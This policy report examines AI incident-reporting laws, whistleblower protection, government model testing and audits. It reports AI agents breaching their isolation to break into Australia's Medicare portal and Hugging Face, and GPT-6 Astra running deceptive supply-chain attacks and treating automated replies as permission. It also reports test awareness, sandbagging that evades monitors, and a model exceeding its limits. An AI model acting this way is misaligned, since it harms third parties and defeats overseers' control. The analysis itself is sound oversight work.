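In a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, several civil society groups objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They said the EU should be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. They wanted to keep the Code and asked the Commission to enforce it fully, moving from requests to evaluations and, if necessary, to fines and removal from the market.

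The Code's defenders reply that it requires much more than companies would do on their own. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says its safety chapter sets a minimum standard that goes "far beyond current industry practices". Signatories have to cover the named risks, set measurable risk tiers and send the results to a regulator that can demand more. A limit set by the EU could also be wrong or soon out of date.

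Some developers want industry to have a larger role. According to Borak, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued in September that industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could address cyber risks and prevent a race to the bottom. Faster standards would help the AI Office, which has to judge companies against the state of the art, but they would also give those companies more influence over what counts as the state of the art.

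The reply is convincing about what companies must disclose but less so about the limits themselves, because the AI Office has not publicly rejected any provider's judgement that a risk was acceptable. The Commission may also hesitate for reasons unrelated to safety, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, it will have to decide whether their risk assessments were good enough.

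## How governments learn that safeguards have failed

A developer, a victim or an employee can tell the government that a safeguard has failed. Incident-reporting rules require the developer to do so because it holds the records of what its model did, but it can report only what it has noticed. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from OpenAI's systems and broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI took a week to trace one attack to its agents and almost two months to find another.

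### What a developer must report

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
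4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit the behaviour.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, has the same list. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets different deadlines for different kinds of harm.

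| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | EU Code, for companies that signed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One of the four kinds of incident | One of the same four kinds | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach that the model led to, or probably led to |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
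| Start of the deadline | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe so | The company becomes aware that its model was involved |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services (OES) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | No separate deadline |
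| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records law; OES may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies | Exempt from public-records law; the office may share reports with other government bodies | Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to keep such information confidential |

Three of the four state categories apply only after harm has happened, and two of those require death or injury. The EU Code covers a serious cyberattack even if it hurts nobody.

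The Code also requires fuller reports. California's form requires the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Under the Code, the first report must also describe the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. A final report, due within 60 days of the resolution, must analyse the root cause and include any related pattern of near misses.

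Every deadline in the table depends on what the developer knows, so a company that monitors its models poorly gets more time. Under New York's wording, a developer that has good reason to believe an incident occurred can't postpone the deadline by leaving its internal inquiry unfinished. The Code goes further and directs companies to look for incidents in police reports, news coverage, social media, research papers and incident databases, while SB 53 sets no minimum for this kind of monitoring.

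A developer may also worry that a report will be used against it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says that the European Commission does not consider reporting a serious incident an admission of wrongdoing, but that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice. SB 53 gives no such assurance. A large developer can be fined for failing to report, but a report might reveal that it broke its own safety framework, a violation with the same maximum penalty.

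### The Medicare portal

The first break-in happened in Australia, which did not require such incidents to be reported. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament. Services Australia runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

| Date, Australian Eastern Standard Time | What happened |
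|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 am | An OpenAI agent breaks into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally after a review of past test and training runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for cybersecurity tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's cybersecurity team finds the email in a daily check |
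| 15 September | The team confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent ran inside the company without the safeguards that public models usually have. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government health body, then turned to the Medicare portal. OpenAI told Services Australia that it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted any data.

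OpenAI emailed the government 83 days after the agent entered the portal, which happened on 18 June in California and 19 June in Australia. The company took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least 29 more to report it.

The government caused some of the later delay. Nobody read the email for almost 36 hours, and senior officials learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by the time of that meeting, but this doesn't show that Altman knew about it.

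A reporting deadline would have shortened the delay after OpenAI found the break-in, but it would not have helped OpenAI find it sooner. If OpenAI first became aware of the incident on 12 August, a five-day deadline like the EU Code's would have required a report by 17 August, 24 days before the email. California's 15-day deadline would have required one by 27 August.

The report might also have gone to the wrong place. None of the three sets of rules requires a developer to tell the victim, and SB 53 doesn't list foreign governments among the bodies to which OES may send a report. SB 53 probably didn't cover the Medicare incident anyway, because nobody was hurt and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI.

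### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the second break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI gave its account in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and Fortune covered the findings.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
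| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were the likely source and moves to contain them |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, publish reports |

OpenAI's engineers had noticed unauthorised traffic in May. This may have been an earlier warning sign, but it does not mean they knew that a model had broken into another company.

Governments cannot rely on developers alone or victims alone to report failures. Hugging Face disclosed the attack against it four days before OpenAI identified the source. In the Medicare case, OpenAI found the break-in, and Services Australia began investigating only after OpenAI emailed it.

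### Did SB 53 require a report?

The Hugging Face attack doesn't clearly fit any of SB 53's four categories, though many people would expect an AI incident law to cover such an event.

The first category concerns model weights. Even if the agents reached a frontier model's weights on Hugging Face's systems, the category would apply only if this had led to death or bodily injury, and no public account describes any such harm. OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents, but the third category likewise applies only if the loss of control causes death or injury.

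The second category is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The agents' conduct resembles two kinds that the law names, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control. But the most natural reading is that a catastrophic risk materialises only when harm reaches the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody has publicly shown damage close to that. A smaller harm might count if the same incident could have become a catastrophe, but that reading would stretch the wording.

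That leaves the fourth category, which has several parts:

- The model must be a frontier model. It probably was, since critics thought it had reached the highest cyber-risk level in OpenAI's own framework, although the legal test is how much computing power went into training it.
- It must use deceptive techniques. This is the hardest part to prove. SB 53 doesn't define deception, but the *Code of Practice for GPAI* describes it as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. An agent that exploits a flaw to leave its test environment has broken through a barrier, but it hasn't necessarily misled anyone.
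- It must use those techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents attacked Hugging Face, but they also got around the isolation that OpenAI had imposed on them. OpenAI could argue that subverting its controls was a side effect, though a court might find it enough that the agents did so on the way to something else.
- The behaviour must occur outside a test designed to elicit it. The agents were in a cybersecurity test, which was presumably meant to measure hacking and not whether they would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. The exception therefore probably doesn't apply.
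- The behaviour must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents working together to attack a real company are strong evidence of this. OpenAI could reply that the actual damage was far below the catastrophic threshold, but this part of the law concerns risk.

It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI had to file a report. That depends mainly on whether the agents deceived the company, which an investigator could settle only by reading the agents' messages and OpenAI's logs. If they did, and OpenAI knew enough by 20 July to discover the incident, its report was due on 4 August. If the deception came to light later, the deadline was also later. The public cannot look up whether OpenAI filed a report, and OES's annual summaries will contain only anonymised totals and similar information.

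New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline but uses the same definition, so it wouldn't have resolved the uncertainty. The EU Code fits the case better because it expressly counts cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. If OpenAI became aware of its model's role on 20 July, a report would have been due by 25 July, provided the AI Act covers a model in testing. That question is also unresolved in the Commission's inquiry.

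A reasonable argument for California's narrow definition is that developers run so many tests that a small state office could be overwhelmed by reports of trivial failures. But a rule could avoid this by requiring a report whenever a developer's model gains unauthorised access to another organisation's computers. That would cover both the Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins while excluding attacks on simulated networks. Companies would have a clearer rule to follow, and nobody would have to judge whether a model was deceptive.

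### What the outside investigators found

Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports alongside OpenAI's on 26 August. METR measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research studies ways to keep them under control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring system worked, and less to steal the answers.

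These findings were far more detailed than a report under SB 53, which needs only a "short and plain statement" of what happened. They are also relevant to the fourth category, because unsanctioned messages could be evidence of agents hiding what they were doing. But METR and Redwood have no legal power over OpenAI, so they couldn't compel it to hand over logs or make its staff testify, and OpenAI could ignore their recommendations.

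US Senator Josh Hawley opened a probe into the breach in September, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). A single senator can ask questions and attract publicity but cannot force a company to reply. A Senate committee can subpoena documents and testimony. Congress can then change the law or refer evidence to prosecutors, but it cannot fine a company for unsafe testing. California's Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission, which opened its own inquiry, can go to court.

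### What Australia's inquiries could and couldn't do

Australia's parliament had already set up a committee on AI in August. At a hearing in early October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the Medicare breach, as White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. Anthropic also appeared at the hearing. Kwon said OpenAI had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, and that the company would support mandatory incident reporting, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

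The committee could question Kwon in public and make recommendations, but it couldn't fine OpenAI or order it to change its tests. On 12 October its Labor chair and Liberal deputy chair wrote to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* reports that they proposed requiring developers that deploy frontier models or agents in Australia to track incidents and report them by clear deadlines. They also wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies.

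The government had meanwhile ordered a rapid review by its own agencies. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations but didn't publish the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The agencies included Services Australia, which had missed OpenAI's email for a day and a half, so the government was partly reviewing its own conduct. The emails that exposed the delays came out on 23 November, after Senator Fatima Payman requested them.

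Ministers announced more than the review had recommended. The review asked the government only to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that it set no reporting rule or start date. But the government said the same day that it would require frontier companies to report incidents promptly and create a regulator to enforce this, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Until then, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose incidents, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* points out.

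The committee's final report, which made 46 recommendations, proposes a way to make reporting less risky for companies. Regulators could not penalise a company using certain information it must report about possible unauthorised activity, but they could still investigate independently and impose a penalty based on what they found. This seems a sensible compromise, because early warning is often worth more than an extra fine. But the law would have to distinguish carefully between evidence from a company's report and evidence the regulator would have found anyway, or a company could try to protect itself by reporting everything.

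OpenAI is not expected to face consequences in Australia for the Medicare incident. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law, but also that police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the lack of a police case is weak evidence that the conduct was lawful. The government is considering a new offence of failing to prevent an AI model from causing harm, which would make the company liable without requiring prosecutors to show that a person intended the break-in.

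### Employees who speak up

If OpenAI had decided not to report the Medicare breach, an employee might have been the government's best chance of hearing about it. SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against certain employees ("covered employees") for reporting that the company has broken the law's requirements, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the claim, but not proof. The protection applies to reports made to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate.

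Developers may not use contracts or internal policies to prevent these disclosures. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports at least quarterly with officers and directors who are not accused in them. If an employee sues and shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. That is a higher standard of proof than in most civil cases. The court can order temporary relief while the case continues and make the developer pay the employee's legal fees.

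The main weakness is the law's narrow definition of a covered employee. It includes only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it doesn't mention contractors or former employees. An engineer who maintains servers might be the first to notice that agents in training are contacting outside websites. She might not be covered, although a colleague on the incident-response team probably would be.

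California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, would still protect the engineer if she reported a suspected violation of law to the authorities. But she might have trouble identifying a violation. If SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report an incident like the Hugging Face attack, the company wouldn't break the reporting rule by staying silent about it. She would need reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken another law or its own framework, and the framework may be too vague for her to tell.

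SB 53 also doesn't protect covered employees who go to journalists. It makes sense to report an unpatched security flaw to the authorities first, because publishing it could help attackers. But if the authorities ignore an employee's warning, SB 53 gives the employee no protected way to tell the public. Starting in 2027, the Attorney General will publish anonymised summaries of covered employees' reports, but these may come too late or be too general to help.

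The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, as Morrison Foerster notes in its comparison of the two laws, so employees in New York will have to rely on general employment law. The EU Code lists a policy against retaliation among the features of a healthy risk culture. The policy covers people who give authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true, and its wording isn't limited to safety staff.

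Employees with a lot to lose may stay silent even when the law protects them. Former employees told a House of Commons committee that commercial pressure, contractual restrictions and financial disincentives can discourage staff from raising concerns, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee listed poor whistleblower protection and the lack of mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses among ten weaknesses in the UK's safeguards. SB 53's ban on restrictive contracts addresses part of the problem for covered employees in California, but other employees may still risk their jobs by raising concerns.

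## Government testing of models before and after release

Governments can test models for weaknesses, sometimes before public release, whereas incident reports reach them only after a safeguard has failed. The main government testers are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Both rely on developers for access, and neither can stop a release.

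### How a test works

Governments test models by agreement with developers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major new models before and after public release. AISI likewise tests models that developers choose to share.

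The developer then decides what access to give the testers, which affects how much they can learn. It can offer an early version of the model or a nearly final one, show the model's full written reasoning or only summaries of it, and switch off the filters that protect the public product. Access can also be incomplete. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from the longest simulated cyberattacks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

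Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes AISI's cyber tests, which include 95 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website. AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must combine many steps into one attack. In one range, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Other tests check whether models sabotage safety research or can hide their reasoning from monitors.

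The testers give their results to the developer, which can fix problems and summarise the findings in its system card. AISI publishes some reports itself. If the testers find something alarming, the developer still decides whether to delay the release.

Testing can continue after release. On 1 December 2026 AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra, released three months earlier, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. It tested both on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months building. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to break in, but both models succeeded in every run they finished. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that some British businesses' networks could be vulnerable and advised them to take old systems offline. A test can therefore help the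 public even if the developer changes nothing, because it gives defenders time to prepare.

### How CAISI and AISI compare

| | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | NIST, in the US Department of Commerce | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Basis for access | Voluntary agreements | Developers' cooperation |
| Early funding | Up to $10 million from Congress for its predecessor in 2024 | £100 million for its predecessor in 2023 |
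| Publication | NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency | Publishes some of its own test reports |
| Power to delay a release | None | None |

Both governments set up their institutes without passing a law, so they can change them easily. In 2025, the US Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI).

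The early funding figures suggest that Britain began with much greater ambitions, though they don't show what either body can afford now. AISI accurately describes itself as a research organisation. It lacks a regulator's powers to demand a model or punish a developer that refuses to share one. The European Union's AI Office can require access to a model and seek a fine if the company refuses.

CAISI may have tested more models than its public output suggests. The website Tech Jacks Solutions, citing Forbes, reports that CAISI's director put the number of evaluations at more than 40, and lists agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft. The website misdates a major executive order, so its figures may be unreliable. Even if they are right, the number of tests doesn't show how many of them changed a model or its release date.

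### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. It allows a developer to take three steps:

1. Ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides this after consulting other officials, using classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities.
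2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. Work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, so a company that offered three days would still be within the order's terms. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation.

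Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so agencies cannot use the section to make companies wait for permission. The clause applies only to Section 3. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and the government may have other powers. It has already required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

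The order covers only part of what a safety test might examine. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The order also gives the main decision to the NSA, while the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, is only consulted through NIST. The Congressional Research Service says that the order relies on existing funds and that there could be gaps if major developers decline to take part or the review is too short.

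Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses how much the order sets up, including classified benchmarks and a review period before release. Congress could build on these measures if it later made testing compulsory.

The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised its voluntary framework for testing AI models, but it did not release the document or say what measures the framework would use or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has urged the White House to release the document.

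Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since developers could train their models to pass them and attackers could learn what to look for. It is harder to justify withholding which companies take part, how long the government gets with each model, or what happens after a bad result. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has ignored a warning. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a person harmed by a model could not use it to sue an agency for failing to test.

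### The test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI's public results are much more detailed for one model, GPT-6 Astra. AISI tested it before OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026, and published the findings on 28 September in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). In a supply-chain attack, someone hides malicious code in software that other programs depend on. AI models had recently carried out such attacks on real targets during cybersecurity tests, and AISI wanted to know whether Astra would do the same.

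AISI gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The internet was fake, and other language models simulated the computers, websites and people that Astra dealt with, so nothing it did could reach a real system. Nobody asked it to attack anything outside the exercise.

GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers, sent malicious code to open-source projects, and used fake accounts to argue against security reviewers who had correctly spotted a problem. In some runs, it first made legitimate contributions to a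 project to win its maintainers' trust.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, while the two older models never did, so it was better at recognising that it might need permission. But it did not reliably wait for a person to give it. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

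OpenAI's system card gives different figures for AISI's test. It reports that Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (about 12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. The 12% and 29.2% figures may reflect different sets of runs or ways of counting, so they should not be combined. In the system card's comparison, clear instructions prevented nearly all the attacks, but an agent that runs millions of tasks could cause a lot of harm even at the lower rate.

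For the test, AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to detect and block this kind of activity, to see what the model would attempt if nothing intervened. The 29.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often the public product would attack someone. AISI also designed the scenario to tempt the model, so the figure is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary uses such as editing a spreadsheet.

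The result shows that OpenAI's training had not removed the tendency to attack, so preventing attacks depends more on the filters. AISI did not measure how well the filters work in this test. The unfiltered model's behavior also matters because the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was running inside OpenAI without the usual public safeguards.

### What OpenAI did with the result

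OpenAI included a fairly frank summary of AISI's findings in the system card it published the day it released Astra. The summary covers the fake identities, the malicious code, the cases where Astra went ahead without a person's approval, and the test's limits.

The card's opening overview is more favourable, describing Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI based this on its own tests, including a simulation of 54,218 past coding tasks, in which its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The card's summary of AISI's test gives Astra's results without Sol's, so readers could not tell from it that Astra had done worse. AISI published the comparison 25 days after the launch.

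OpenAI's launch announcement left out the outside findings, according to the security company Socket. Socket's blog post, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, notes that the announcement reported one test in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%.

Both sets of results could be correct. Astra may behave better than Sol on most office work and worse when it is stuck on a hard hacking problem and appears to have internet access. But a developer can choose which test results to put in its announcement, and most customers will not read a long system card to find the others.

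It is unclear whether AISI's finding changed the product. OpenAI added monitoring that can pause or end a conversation when the model seems to be acting without authority. In the card, OpenAI says that its internal use of Astra shaped these safeguards, and it links stricter controls on training and testing to the Hugging Face attack. AISI's work may also have influenced some of these changes. Outsiders would know if developers had to state what they changed after each government finding, or why they changed nothing.

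### Short access and models that recognise tests

AISI had limited time with Astra and could not finish testing how well monitors would catch the model while it was working as an agent. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had three days with the model and could see its reasoning on two of them. Testers with so little time may have to choose between checking for known problems and looking for new ones. AISI was able to run the Astra test because earlier incidents had shown it what to look for, and it says the problem of spotting failures no previous model has shown is still unsolved.

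A model may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only because it knew the targets were fake, AISI's result would be much weaker evidence of danger. But a model that attacks only targets it believes are fake could still cause harm if it is wrong. In earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated before they acted against real systems.

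The same problem affects reassuring results. Apollo found mentions of being in a test in Astra's reasoning in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Given this level of awareness and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

Models could also do badly on tests on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The experiment does not show that Astra sandbags without being told to, but it does mean that a low score on a government's test of dangerous abilities is weaker evidence of safety than it was for earlier models.

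Some of these limits would remain even with unlimited access. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative about a model outside the specific settings of a test. More time would still help, because testers could try more settings and follow up on odd results.

### Who is responsible after a test

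A government test that finds no problems does not transfer the developer's legal duties to the government. A large developer in California must still follow its own safety framework, and a provider in the European Union must still assess and reduce systemic risks. A test under Executive Order 14409 also does not amount to approval, because the order does not create an approval process. Liability law separately determines whether a company could cite the result in court as evidence that it took reasonable care.

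AISI is careful about what it claims. Its December report states that the results "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged". According to OpenAI's card, AISI looked for only a small range of bad behaviour in Astra and made no claim about whether monitors could oversee the model overall. These disclaimers apply to good results as well as bad ones. AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research in its tests, but that does not guarantee that Astra never would.

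Companies' public statements can make government testing sound like a review that ends in a pass or a fail. For example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra for the White House's review and called the process "productive". That may be entirely accurate, but the public does not know what the government found or whether it had any objections. A more useful statement would include the version tested, how long the testers had, which safeguards were on, what they found and what the company did about it.

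Testing gives the state some responsibility. AISI, like the audit offices Bovens describes, can expose a problem, but no minister or regulator in Britain has a duty to respond by restricting the model. Under the White House framework, even exposing a problem is optional. If officials learn that a model is dangerous and say nothing, they have made a decision that affects the public, and the public has no way to question it.

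The Federal Aviation Administration shared the blame for the Boeing 737 MAX crashes because it had certified the aircraft. A government that tests AI models without approving them can avoid that kind of blame. Its agencies can also more easily be honest about a model's faults, because they have no earlier approval to defend. But a developer can benefit from the reassurance of a government test while the government accepts no responsibility for the result.

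Government testers are directly responsible for how they run their tests. In July 2026, AISI carried out 122 runs with seven models to compare two cyber ranges, and some of the agents acted outside the limits it had intended. AISI had turned on live internet access and disabled the cyber classifiers on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the model took two unauthorised actions while looking for a way into the simulated network. AISI had named several systems as out of bounds but had not told the agents exactly how they could use the internet, and it accepts that this omission may have contributed. Both organisations bear some responsibility, OpenAI for building a model that overstepped its limits and AISI for setting those limits and disabling a safeguard.

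Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI made a different setup error with Zero Energy, starting the models further inside the network than it had planned. This time the models had no internet access, which made the test safer for everyone else but less realistic, since a human attacker could go online and download tools.

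## Outside auditors and who they work for

Government testers mostly examine models. An auditor can also examine the company behind a model, to check whether staff followed the safety framework, who approved a release, and whether the company's public statements match its internal records. The signatories of the White House Accord have agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. In both cases the developer chooses its own auditor.

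### The parts of an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a review in which outsiders use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. Some of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they could benefit from the demand for audits that they recommend creating.

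Alder, the imaginary California developer, promised four weeks of outside testing for any model that broke into its simulated network too often, and an auditor could check whether it kept that promise.

| Part of the audit | Question | Alder's audit |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What does the auditor examine? | The new model alone, or also versions that only staff use |
| Access | What can the auditor see? | Test logs, release records, the outside team's contract, and the engineers |
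| Standard | What does the auditor judge the company against? | Alder's framework, the law, or other developers' practice |
| Evidence | What does the auditor collect? | Repeated break-in tests and dated records of the four weeks' work |
| Opinion | What does the auditor conclude, and how firmly? | "We found no sign of a breach" is weaker than "Alder complied" |
| Recipient | Who reads the report? | Alder's board, a regulator, customers or the public |
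| Follow-up | Who acts on a bad finding? | Managers who fix the problem, or a regulator who seeks a penalty |

The choice of standard matters most for a company like Birch, which promised only "safeguards proportionate to the risk". An auditor who held Birch to its own framework would probably report that it had complied. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits need meaningful standards, and they want auditors to judge companies against regulations and industry best practice as well as the companies' own policies.

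An audit's scope can also mislead. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor draws the wrong conclusion about a whole company from an accurate assessment of one part. For example, a developer may protect its flagship product well but have a riskier model that only its staff use. It may loosen a filter after the audit, or take a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window and connect it to tools that let it do harm in small steps. It may also guard its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly.

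An audit of ChatGPT alone could have missed the internal agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal. This is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover a company's models, computing hardware and decision-making together. Hardware records can reveal a large undisclosed training run.

Audits also go out of date, because a company can change a model or its filters within days. The paper therefore proposes that each finding list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true.

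### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support. With black-box access, the auditor can send a model requests and read its answers. Gray-box access reveals some of the model's internal workings, and white-box access reveals all of them. Brundage and colleagues stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

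| Level | Length and rough cost | Main access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access with filters on or off, the model's written reasoning, some internal documents, key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
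| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Gray-box access, samples of training and test logs, computing records, decision records, staff from several departments | Negligence; selective use of favourable tests; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring; tampered hardware |
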